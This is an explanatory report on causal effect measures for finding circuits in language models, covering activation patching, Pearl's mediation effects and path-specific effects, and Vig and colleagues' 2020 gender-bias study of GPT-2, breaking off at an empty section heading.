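# Causal effect measures for finding circuits in language models

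## Language models as networks that can be intervened on

A causal effect measure is a number that indicates how much one internal part of a language model affects one behaviour. Researchers obtain it by running the model, overwriting the values that the part produces, and recording how much the output changes. The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies the routes by which a cause produces its outcome. Jesse Vig and colleagues applied it to language models in 2020. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such research, credits that work with making the approach popular. The measures are now central evidence in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by its internal computations.

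Anyone with a copy of a language model's weights can set any number computed inside the network to the value it would have had on a different input, then rerun the computation from there as often as they like. A statistician who studies people can rarely do the equivalent, such as setting a patient's blood pressure to the value it would have had under a different treatment.

### From text to next-token scores

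Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which ranks it as a candidate for what comes next. Tokens can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and different models split the same text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

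The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In pythia-1b, an open research model used as an example here, the list has 2,048 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (16 in pythia-1b), each with an attention part and an MLP part.

The attention part consists of attention heads that work in parallel, eight per layer in pythia-1b. Heads move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes weights over only that position and earlier ones, then outputs a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to its original size. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the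 neurons, and each MLP layer of pythia-1b has 8,192 of them.

After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model does this at every position, but only the probabilities at the last position are used to continue the text. Each run yields one new token, which the software appends to the text before running the model again.

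### The residual stream

Heads and MLP layers do not replace the vector they work on. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream, and much of the later work on circuits rests on their description of it. At the end of layer *L*, the stream holds

stream after layer *L* = token embedding + sum, over layers 1 to *L*, of (attention output + MLP output).

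The output of an attention layer is a sum with one term per head. Most implementations join the heads' results into one long vector and multiply it by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own output matrix and adding up the products. We can therefore talk about a single head's contribution, which would make little sense if the layer combined its heads nonlinearly.

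Elhage and colleagues worked this out on toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. The sum carries over to large models, but these normalise the stream before each component and again before unembedding, so the size of one contribution to the logits depends on the size of the total. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the normalisation as close to a rescaling for any fixed input, as do most researchers.

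The additive formula doesn't show that later terms depend on earlier ones. Each component's output is a nonlinear function of the stream at the point where the component reads it, so changing an early head's output also changes many later terms in the sum.

### A graph with a way around every component

The model can therefore be drawn as a graph, with one node for the embedded prompt, one for each head and each MLP layer, and one for the output scores. Whatever a component adds to the stream stays there unless a later component cancels it (Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this), so each component has an arrow to every component in later layers and another to the output. All arrows point forward, from earlier layers and positions to later ones, so the graph has no loops.

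In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past each component. One path even runs directly from the embedding to the unembedding, bypassing every component. On its own, this path can only relate the current token to the next one. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which "Obama" often follows. This structure matters for any measurement because the model usually still produces sensible output when a researcher disables one component, and because a change to one component reaches the output along many paths, some direct and some through other components whose outputs change as a result.

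Mueller and colleagues propose treating this computational graph as a causal graph. The prompt is the cause, the output is the effect, and everything between them is a potential mediator, a variable through which the cause acts. Here, an **activation** is the set of numbers that a part of the model outputs while processing a given text. A **component** is a part that researchers can intervene on: a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a learned feature (a direction in activation space that researchers extract with a separate method). A **circuit** is a subgraph, made up of some of the nodes and arrows, that is thought to carry out a particular behaviour.

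A circuit can be very small. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that 18 neurons and one attention head capture the main channel through which pythia-1b matches a verb to a singular or plural subject. The model has 131,072 neurons, and its attention heads and MLP layers alone come to 144 components, which have about 10^43 possible subsets. Researchers can't test them all, so they need a score to decide where to look.

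### Why reading an activation is not enough

A natural way to score an activation is by how much information it contains about the property in question. Researchers measure this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as whether the subject is singular, from the model's activations. If a probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain that information. Probing dominated the study of language models in the late 2010s, and it is sufficient for some purposes, such as flagging dangerous inputs, where a monitor only has to detect them.

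A successful probe does not show that the model uses the property being probed, and Barez and colleagues give several reasons. The property may be left over from earlier processing, and no later layer may use it. The probe may have detected something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. A flexible enough probe may even compute the property itself from activations that do not hold it in a useful form.

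Experiments have found cases where what a probe can read from a model's activations differs from what affects the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count very well from the positions that show the objects, yet swapping the activations there no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little, but swapping the activations flipped the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in a language model, using a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Removing the learned features most closely aligned with the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as removing features chosen by a method that took their activity into account.

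To find out what a model uses, one has to intervene on it and observe the effect. But as the counting experiments also show, an intervention can reveal that an activation matters without revealing what information it carries. A probe may still help identify that information.

### One patching experiment in three runs

The standard intervention is activation patching, which means running the model on one prompt while replacing a component's activation with its value from another prompt. In a pair of prompts from Yao and colleagues, the verb should be *is* after "The key to the cabinet" and *are* after "The keys to the cabinet". "Cabinet" is singular in both, so the word just before the verb doesn't indicate which form is correct. The prompts differ in a single token, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other. A researcher could use them to test whether a certain head in a middle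 layer carries the subject's number to the last position, where the model predicts the verb.

In the clean run, the model processes "The key to the cabinet", and the researcher stores the head's output at the last position. In the counterfactual run (many papers say "corrupted"), the model processes "The keys to the cabinet", and the researcher records the scores. The patched run uses the counterfactual prompt again, but the researcher replaces the head's output at the last position with the stored one. This leaves earlier computation unchanged, and the model computes everything after the head from the altered residual stream.

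The table shows what the three runs might give. The numbers are invented.

| Run | Logit of *is* | Logit of *are* | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ("key") | 14.0 | 11.0 | +3.0 |
| Counterfactual ("keys") | 11.5 | 13.5 | −2.0 |
| Patched ("keys", with the head's output from "key") | 12.5 | 13.0 | −0.5 |

The last column is the logit difference, which is the score of the verb that is correct for the clean prompt minus the score of the wrong verb. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities, because the softmax denominator cancels. Yao and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.48 in the fully trained pythia-1b, which corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of the correct verb.

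Patching this one head moved the logit difference from −2.0 to −0.5. Whether 1.5 is a lot depends on how far apart the two prompts were to begin with, so researchers usually normalise:

score = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual) = (−0.5 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.3.

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, use this formula, with a tiny constant in the denominator, to compare verb agreement across languages. They average the logit differences over 50 prompts per contrast before dividing, and repeat the experiment for every head in the model to find which ones matter. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) reports that in a Gemma model, head 7 in layer 13 has the largest effect on English agreement, while one head in layer 17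 pushes towards the wrong verb.

Scores can therefore fall below 0 or above 1. When the two prompts give nearly the same logit difference, the denominator is close to zero and the score can take almost any value. Gidi and colleagues also drop every prompt on which the model gets the verb wrong. This is sensible for studying how the model produces correct agreement, but the resulting map does not explain the errors.

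### Reading the score

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to other metrics because it fits the additive structure of the residual stream. A component that always adds the same vector shifts the logit difference by about the same amount regardless of the other components. The component's effect on a probability depends on the starting probabilities. By their estimate, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The logit difference also does not change when a component raises the logits of *is* and *are* equally, for example because it detects that a verb is due.

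The same metric can produce false positives. Suppose the patched run had left *is* at 11.5 and lowered *are* to 12.0. The logit difference would again be −0.5 and the score again 0.3, even though the patch would not have raised the singular verb's logit relative to the rest of the vocabulary. A patch that damages the computation can produce this result because the counterfactual run starts with a high logit for the wrong answer, which therefore has the most room to fall. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers' logits separately.

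The choice of the second prompt matters at least as much as the metric, because patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark, whereas pairing it with its Italian translation finds the components that register the language. Our prompts differ in grammatical number ("key" and "keys"), so a head that both sentences need would score 0 if its activations were the same in each.

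One can also patch in the other direction, putting the head's output from "keys" into the run on "key". This is called noising, while inserting clean activations into the counterfactual run is called denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two can give different results. In our example, noising might lower the logit difference only from +3.0 to +2.5, which is a tenth of the distance between the two prompts' logit differences, whereas denoising covered three tenths. Both experiments use the same head and the same two activations, and differ only in the state of the rest of the model.

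The researcher can compute the 0.3 from the three passes, but it is less clear that the effect belongs to the head, because later components recomputed after the patch and caused part of the shift. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* whether a head that moves the logit difference by 0.5 would still do so after a change to a head upstream. Reusing the number in an explanation requires that it would. Patching one place at a time generally cannot test this, because it never changes the upstream head while setting the downstream one independently. Even if each of the 144 components had a score that was truly its own, the scores might fit several circuits that work in different ways rather than single out one.

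## Direct and indirect effects in statistics, 1992 to 2005

Epidemiologists and computer scientists were studying how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step long before researchers applied patching to language models. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001, reissued online in 2013) illustrates the problem with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease and may also strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. If treated patients recover more often, some of the improvement may have come through the aspirin.

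Which effect matters depends on the decision. A regulator who expects patients to go on using aspirin as they do now needs the drug's total effect, while a doctor advising them on aspirin needs to know the drug's effect at a given dose of aspirin. Direct and indirect effects can also oppose each other. Pearl cites a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. The pill's total effect on thrombosis could be close to zero even if its direct effect is harmful.

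### Defining the effects

Let X be the treatment, with x = 1 for treated and x = 0 for untreated, the reference condition. M is the mediator (aspirin intake) and Y is the outcome. For a single patient, M(x) is the amount of aspirin the patient would take under treatment x, and Y(x, m) is the outcome under treatment x with aspirin intake set to m. If nobody interferes with the aspirin, the outcome under treatment x is Y(x, M(x)). Pearl's effects are differences between such outcomes:

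- Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).
- Controlled direct effect at m = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m). The treatment changes while aspirin stays at a dose that the researcher chose.
- Natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)). The patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
- Natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). The patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

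These are unit-level effects, meaning they concern one patient. The average effects are their means over a population. For example, the average natural indirect effect is E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))], where E is the mean.

Controlled and natural direct effects can differ sharply. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because this patient takes no aspirin when untreated, but the controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too, even though the patient recovers when treated. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes a similar case from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then works with them against the disease.

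The natural direct effect is useful if the manufacturer finds a way to remove the headaches and wants to know whether the drug would still work. A trial that gave everyone the same dose of aspirin would not show this, because patients would still take aspirin for other reasons, in varying amounts.

### Why holding variables constant is not enough

We can isolate the direct effect of X on Y by holding the mediator M constant, which leaves only the arrow from X to Y. To isolate the indirect effect, we would have to block that arrow while keeping the route through M open. But the arrow has no variable on it to hold constant, and holding X constant blocks both routes. For this reason, Pearl still treated indirect effects as lacking operational meaning in his 2000 book.

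The natural indirect effect avoids the problem by giving different parts of the system different treatments. Y responds as if the patient were untreated, while M takes the value it would have under treatment. Pearl uses a hiring example to show that this combination can correspond to a real policy. If the law forbids employers to ask about an applicant's gender, and they have no other indication of it, any remaining effect of gender on hiring must come through qualifications. The law disables the direct arrow from gender to hiring without fixing the value of any variable in the model.

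Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect in linear models. In other models, the difference depends on the level at which we hold the mediator.

### A worked example

Suppose M = x and Y = x + 2M + 3xM, and x goes from 0 to 1. The outcome for each combination of treatment and mediator is then:

| | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 6 |

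Since M(0) = 0 and M(1) = 1, the total effect is 6 − 0 = 6. The natural direct effect is 1 − 0 = 1, and the natural indirect effect is 2 − 0 = 2. These add up to 3, half of the total. The other 3 comes from the term 3xM, which contributes only when both x and M have changed.

The controlled direct effect is 1 + 3m, which is 1 at m = 0, 4 at m = 1 and 7 at m = 2. Subtracting it from 6 would give an "indirect effect" of 5, 2 or −1, depending on m.

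Pearl's identity does hold in general. It says that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse transition, from x = 1 back to x = 0:

TE(0→1) = NDE(0→1) − NIE(1→0).

For the reverse transition, the treated condition is the reference and only the mediator goes back, so the indirect effect is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1)) = 1 − 6 = −5. The identity gives 1 − (−5) = 6, as it should. Written out, the right-hand side is

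[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] − [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1))],

and the mixed term Y(1, M(0)) cancels, leaving the total effect.

In a linear model, the forward and reverse indirect effects have the same size and opposite signs. If Y = ax + bM and M = cx, moving the mediator forward adds bc to the outcome and moving it back subtracts bc, whatever the value of x. The total effect is therefore a + bc, the direct effect plus the indirect effect. Without the term 3xM, our example would have a direct effect of 1, an indirect effect of 2 and a total effect of 3.

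The effects also add up in nonlinear models if Y is a function of x plus a function of M, because a given change in M then shifts Y by the same amount at either value of x. They can fail to add up only if the mediator's effect on Y depends on the treatment, which statisticians call interaction.

### Two indirect effects and their names

In the example, there are two reasonable ways to measure how much of the effect runs through the mediator M. Switching on only M raises the outcome by 2, while switching off only M, with everything else on, lowers it by 5. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) laid the groundwork for separating such effects and introduced the names "pure" and "total".

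| Effect | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 6 |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 2 |
| Total direct effect (TDE) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) | 4 |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 5 |
| Interaction effect (INT) | TIE − PIE | 3 |

The total effect (TE) equals both PDE + TIE (1 + 5) and TDE + PIE (4 + 2). The two sums differ in whether the interaction counts toward the indirect or the direct effect. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele made the interaction a separate term, the "mediated interaction", so that TE = PDE + PIE + INT (1 + 2 + 3). His fuller scheme, set out in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, also splits the pure direct effect in two, but the size of each part depends on an arbitrary reference level for the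 mediator.

Pearl preferred "natural" to "pure", and the word has caused confusion since. His natural direct effect is the PDE, and his natural indirect effect (NIE) is the PIE, which is 2 in the example. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, say they adopt Pearl's terminology but define the natural indirect effect as the TIE, which is 5. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids this ambiguity by using the clumsier names "pure natural" and "total natural" indirect effect. Several 2026 papers on language models also write "NIE" for the total version. The rest of this report uses PIE and TIE as defined in the table, whatever name a source gives them.

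The same definitions apply to the patching experiment with "key" and "keys". The clean prompt is the treated condition, the counterfactual prompt is the reference, and the attention head is the mediator. The head's PIE is the gain of 1.5 from denoising, and its TIE is the loss of 0.5 from noising. The interaction is therefore −1.0, meaning the head contributed less when the rest of the model was already processing the clean prompt.

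The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure effects. Suppose the four outcomes in the first table had been 1 and 3 in the top row and 2 and 6 in the bottom row. Measured as differences, the pure direct effect is 1, the pure indirect effect is 2 and the total effect is 5, which leaves an interaction of 2. Measured as ratios, the treatment alone doubles the outcome, the mediator alone triples it, and both together multiply it by 6, so there is no interaction. Steen and Vansteelandt point out that the two-part decomposition works on either scale, except that ratios are multiplied rather than added.

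### What a trial can identify

An effect is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions fix its value uniquely. Randomising the treatment is enough to identify the average total effect, and randomising both the treatment and aspirin is enough to identify the average controlled direct effect.

The natural effects are harder to identify because they contain mixed outcomes such as Y(1, M(0)). To produce this outcome, a doctor would have to treat a patient and give them the amount of aspirin they would have taken if untreated. The doctor can learn that amount only by leaving the patient untreated, and then can no longer treat the same patient under the same conditions. Robins and Greenland showed that direct and indirect effects are not separately identifiable when researchers randomise only the exposure, even in a crossover trial, where each person is exposed in one period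 and unexposed in another. Randomising the intermediate variable as well solves the problem if it never interacts with the exposure, because the controlled direct effect is then the same at every level of that variable. If the two interact, researchers still cannot separate the effects, but they can estimate the fraction of disease due to the exposure that controlling the intermediate variable could prevent.

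A made-up case shows why these trials cannot determine the average natural direct effect. Suppose a drug gives every patient a headache, for which they take aspirin, and half of the patients would take aspirin even without the drug. The drug cures half of the patients, but only when taken with aspirin. In population A, the patients it can cure are those who would take aspirin anyway, and in population B they are the other half. Any trial that assigns the drug, aspirin or both gives the same result in A and B: half the patients recover on the drug with aspirin, and nobody recovers otherwise. But the average natural direct effect is 0.5 in A and 0 in B, because the patients the drug can cure in B would not take aspirin without the headache.

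Pearl gives a condition that rules out such hidden links. For every x and m, the outcome Y(x, m) must be independent of M(0), the aspirin a patient would take if untreated. It is enough if this holds among patients who share some background traits W, which neither the treatment nor the mediator may affect. Leaving W aside, the mean of the mixed outcome becomes

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ over m of E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] · P(M(0) = m)

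= Σ over m of E[Y(1, m)] · P(M(0) = m).

The first line sorts patients by how much aspirin they would take if untreated. The second uses the independence condition to drop this information from the mean. Separate trials can now supply the two factors: one assigns both drug and aspirin, and another records aspirin use among untreated patients. This gives

PDE = Σ over m of (E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]) · P(M(0) = m),

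and, if M(1) satisfies the matching condition,

PIE = Σ over m of E[Y(0, m)] · (P(M(1) = m) − P(M(0) = m)).

To account for background traits, researchers apply the formulas within each group that shares them, then average the results over the groups. In the made-up example, the PDE formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is wrong for both populations because aspirin habits and responsiveness are linked in each, but in opposite directions.

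Pearl's condition holds automatically in what he calls Markovian models. Their graphs have no loops, and the unobserved influences on different variables are independent of each other. M depends on the treatment and some noise, and Y depends on the treatment, M and independent noise. In such models Pearl can compute the natural effects even from observational data.

Nobody can check the assumption directly, because M(0) describes a world in which the patient is untreated, Y(1, m) describes one in which the same patient is treated, and no study observes both. Steen and Vansteelandt call the assumption cross-world independence and stress that no study design can guarantee it. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, construct a case in which Pearl's model gives the wrong pure direct effect even though it correctly predicts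 every experiment on the treatment, mediator and outcome, so no experiment on those variables could expose the error.

Robins and Richardson report that some critics consider a theory that makes such untestable predictions unscientific. Pearl answered with a scenario in which the pure direct effect equals the result of a possible randomised trial. Robins and Richardson find that this scenario works because it tacitly adds variables to the graph. In the drug example, an added variable might represent the ingredient that causes headaches, which a manufacturer could remove. They find it useful that researchers must specify an intervention, but warn that the intervention is sometimes far-fetched. They also derive bounds on the pure direct effect that need no cross-world assumption and can still be informative.

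### Effects along chosen paths

When a treatment affects Y through several mediators, one can measure its effect along a single route. Pearl defines a path-specific effect by choosing which arrows may carry the change in treatment. Along every other arrow, the receiving variable gets the value that the sending variable would have had under the reference treatment. The path-specific effect is the change in Y that the treatment causes in this modified system. Path patching, a later technique for transformers, uses the same procedure.

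*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) worked out which of these effects can be identified from experiments. Its example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients may take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches.

```
AZT ──> pneumonia ──> antibiotics ──> survival
            │                            ▲
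            └────────────────────────────┘
AZT ──> headaches ──> painkillers ──> survival
AZT ────────────────────────────────> survival
```

To study how AZT and antibiotics interact, a researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as though they had not received AZT. This means blocking the arrow from antibiotics to survival. The calculation then uses two pneumonia values for the same patient, because survival depends directly on the patient's pneumonia status with AZT, while antibiotic use depends on the status without AZT. To compute the effect, we need to know how often each pair of values occurs in the same patient.

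Avin and colleagues prove that experiments cannot supply this, using two small models that predict the same result for every experiment. The version below restates the models in terms of pneumonia, with the treatment labels swapped so that AZT raises the risk. The three types of patient are equally common.

| Patient type | Model 1, without AZT | Model 1, with AZT | Model 2, without AZT | Model 2, with AZT |
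|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pneumonia | healthy | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| B | healthy | pneumonia | healthy | pneumonia |
| C | healthy | pneumonia | healthy | healthy |

In both models, a trial would find pneumonia in a third of patients without AZT and two thirds with it. But in model 1 no patient would get pneumonia both with and without AZT, while in model 2 a third would. This difference changes the path-specific effects. Avin and colleagues add a variable that copies the pneumonia variable, and an outcome that is 1 if either variable is 1 and otherwise depends on a coin flip. If one variable responds as if the patient took AZT and the other as if the patient did not, the probability that the outcome is 1 is 1 in the first model and 5/6 in the second.

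They call a variable in pneumonia's position a **recanting witness** because, like a witness who changes their story, it must take one value along one path and a different value along another. A variable R is a recanting witness if an open path leads from the treatment to R, and both an open and a blocked path lead from R to the outcome. In Markovian models, experiments can identify a path-specific effect exactly when there is no such variable. The corresponding question about painkillers can be answered because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. Blocking the arrow from painkillers to survival is therefore equivalent to blocking the one from AZT to headaches, so headaches never need two values.

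A recanting witness can also make an ordinary indirect effect unidentifiable. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet. The workshops may raise participants' confidence, which may help them find work and also improve their mental health directly. Confidence is then a recanting witness for the whole effect on mental health that runs through finding work, because that effect requires confidence to take its workshop value when it influences employment and its booklet value when it directly influences mental health, or the other way round. The part of the effect that runs from the workshops to employment without passing through confidence, and then to mental health, creates no such conflict, so it remains identifiable in a Markovian model.

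Avin and colleagues note that linear models are again an exception. For other models, Díaz introduced a substitute in 2023, the "recanting twin". It replaces one of the witness's conflicting values with a random draw from the distribution of that value among comparable people, so researchers no longer need to know which values occur together in one person. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compares the substitute with the original effects in 320 simulated settings, using nonlinear models in which a path could help some individuals and harm others. Across four scenarios, the substitute and original effects differed in sign in 5% to 43% of cases, and the paths ranked differently in 15% to 56%. These differences depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's values under the two treatments. Researchers cannot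 observe this correlation in a trial on patients, but they can run a language model on both prompts and record both values.

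## Vig et al. (2020): measuring indirect effects in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, published at NeurIPS. A longer version, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, adds more models, other metrics and an analysis of how effects combine. An edit to the prompt corresponds to the drug in Pearl's example, a neuron or attention head to the aspirin, and the model's preference for one pronoun over another to recovery. The main model is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in several sizes in 2019. The longer version argues that the identification assumptions needed in studies of patients are unnecessary here, because researchers can run the same sentence through the model under any intervention.

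### One prompt, three effects

After "The nurse said that", the model in the paper's worked example gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" a probability of 3.1%. Since the stereotype links nurses with women, "she" is the stereotypical candidate and "he" the anti-stereotypical one. The outcome is the ratio

y = p(anti-stereotypical candidate) / p(stereotypical candidate),

which here is 3.1 / 22.4, or about 0.14. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference, and a ratio below 1 means a stereotypical prediction.

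The treatment, an edit named set-gender, replaces the profession with a word that has the opposite gender by definition, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". After "The man said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, so the ratio rises from 0.14 to 13.1. The total effect is the relative change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

In the notation of the drug example, x = 0 is now the original prompt and x = 1 the edited one. M(x) is the mediator's value on that prompt, Y is the ratio y, and E is the mean over prompts. The three effects are:

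- Total effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1].
- Natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1].
- Natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1].

Vig and colleagues follow Pearl's naming, so their direct effect is the PDE and their indirect effect is the PIE. To measure a neuron's PIE, they run the model on "The nurse said that" with the neuron set to its value from "The man said that". If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.15 (an invented figure), the PIE would be about 0.07.

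Vig et al. divide by the original ratio because it varies widely between prompts. A logit difference is the logarithm of such a ratio, so the nurse example's total effect of 92.6 corresponds to a shift of about 4.5 in the logit difference.

### Neurons and attention weights as mediators

Vig and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one entry of the residual stream vector that a layer passes on. These neurons are different from the ones inside an MLP layer described earlier. GPT-2 small has 768 of them per layer, and the intervention changes them only at the position of the profession word.

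Vig et al. combined 17 templates with 169 professions to make the 2,873 prompts in their Professions dataset. The templates include "The [occupation] said that" and "The [occupation] was promoted because". They kept only professions that are a single token in GPT-2, and excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "actress", from the total effect. As a check, they also put "man" and "woman" into each template. The model always favoured the matching pronoun, by factors ranging from 2.5 to 55.4.

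The attention experiments use Winobias and Winogender, two datasets that test for gender bias in pronoun resolution. One Winobias prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, which is the stereotypical reading, while "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. The outcome is again the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by that of the stereotypical one, where each continuation's probability is taken to be the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The swap-gender edit changes "she" to "he".

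Here the mediator is a head's attention weights at the pronoun, while the vectors that the head averages still come from the current run. This intervention is narrower than the one in the example with "key" and "keys", which patches a head's whole output.

The Winobias development set had 160 suitable prompts, its test set had 130, and Winogender had 44. Most of the reported results come from a filtered version of the Winobias development set, which leaves out prompts with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. For GPT-2 small, 87 of the 160 prompts remained.

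### Total effects by model size

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Layers | Heads per layer | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 82 | 6 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 12 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 24 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | 36 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 48 | 25 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 |
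| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 | 12 | 12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The last three columns give the average total effects. With random weights, these effects are far smaller for Professions and somewhat smaller for the other datasets, so Vig and colleagues attribute the bias to training. They also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias, perhaps because larger models reproduce their training text more accurately. The Winobias results mostly support this. Without the filter, the effects are smaller but still rise from 0.01 in the distilled model to 0.66 in XL. The Professions results show no steady trend with size, although XL has by far the largest effect.

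The total effect on Professions also measures more than bias. Suppose a model had no preference between "he" and "she" after "The nurse said that", but gave a ratio of 13.1 after "The man said that". Its total effect would be 12.1, even though it has no bias about nurses and correctly gives "he" a higher probability after "man". On Winobias, a model without gender bias would score 0, because swapping the pronoun would not change its relative preference between the two continuations. The Professions effects do track stereotypes to some extent, since their logarithms correlate at 0.35 to 0.45 with crowdsourced ratings of how gendered each profession is.

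### Finding a small set of components

To find out how many heads it takes to reproduce the effect of all of them, one has to intervene on sets of heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form about 770 trillion different sets of 10. Vig and colleagues use two shortcuts:

- TOP-K measures every component separately and takes the k components with the largest effects. This requires one evaluation per component, or 144 for the heads of GPT-2 small.
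- GREEDY starts with the best single component. It then tries each remaining component together with those already chosen, and adds the one that increases the joint effect most. Choosing 10 heads this way takes 1,395 evaluations.

TOP-K may select several heads that have the same function. GREEDY accounts for this overlap, but it never removes a component it has added. It would be guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible result if adding a component never reduced the joint effect and each addition helped less as the set grew. Some heads do reduce the joint effect, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

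In GPT-2 small, 10 heads are enough to match the joint effect of all 144 on Winobias. The first six heads that GREEDY picks are in layers 4 and 5. Across the four smaller GPT-2 models, 4% to 8% of heads are enough on Winobias and Winogender.

Some of the top heads seem to have distinct roles. In the nurse and farmer example, head 10 in layer 5 attends from the pronoun to the stereotypical candidate, head 8 in the same layer attends to the words after that candidate, and head 6 in layer 4 attends to the anti-stereotypical candidate. In 2019, Vig had already linked head 10 in layer 5 to pronoun resolution by inspecting its attention patterns, so two different methods identified the same head.

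Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so the joint effect of all heads is a net figure, which a few heads with large positive effects can reach on their own.

GREEDY would take too long for neurons, so the researchers used TOP-K and added neurons in blocks of 96. GPT-2 small has 9,984 neurons, counting the embedding and 12 layers. On Professions, about 4% of them (roughly 400) together match the effect of the full set, and 57% of these are in the embedding or the first layer.

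This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the two prompts differ in only one word. Replacing all 768 entries of that word's embedding turns one prompt into the other, so the later layers compute exactly what they would for the edited prompt. Replacing those entries, which are just under 8% of the neurons, must therefore reproduce the whole effect. TOP-K roughly halved the number of neurons needed.

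### Adding up separate effects

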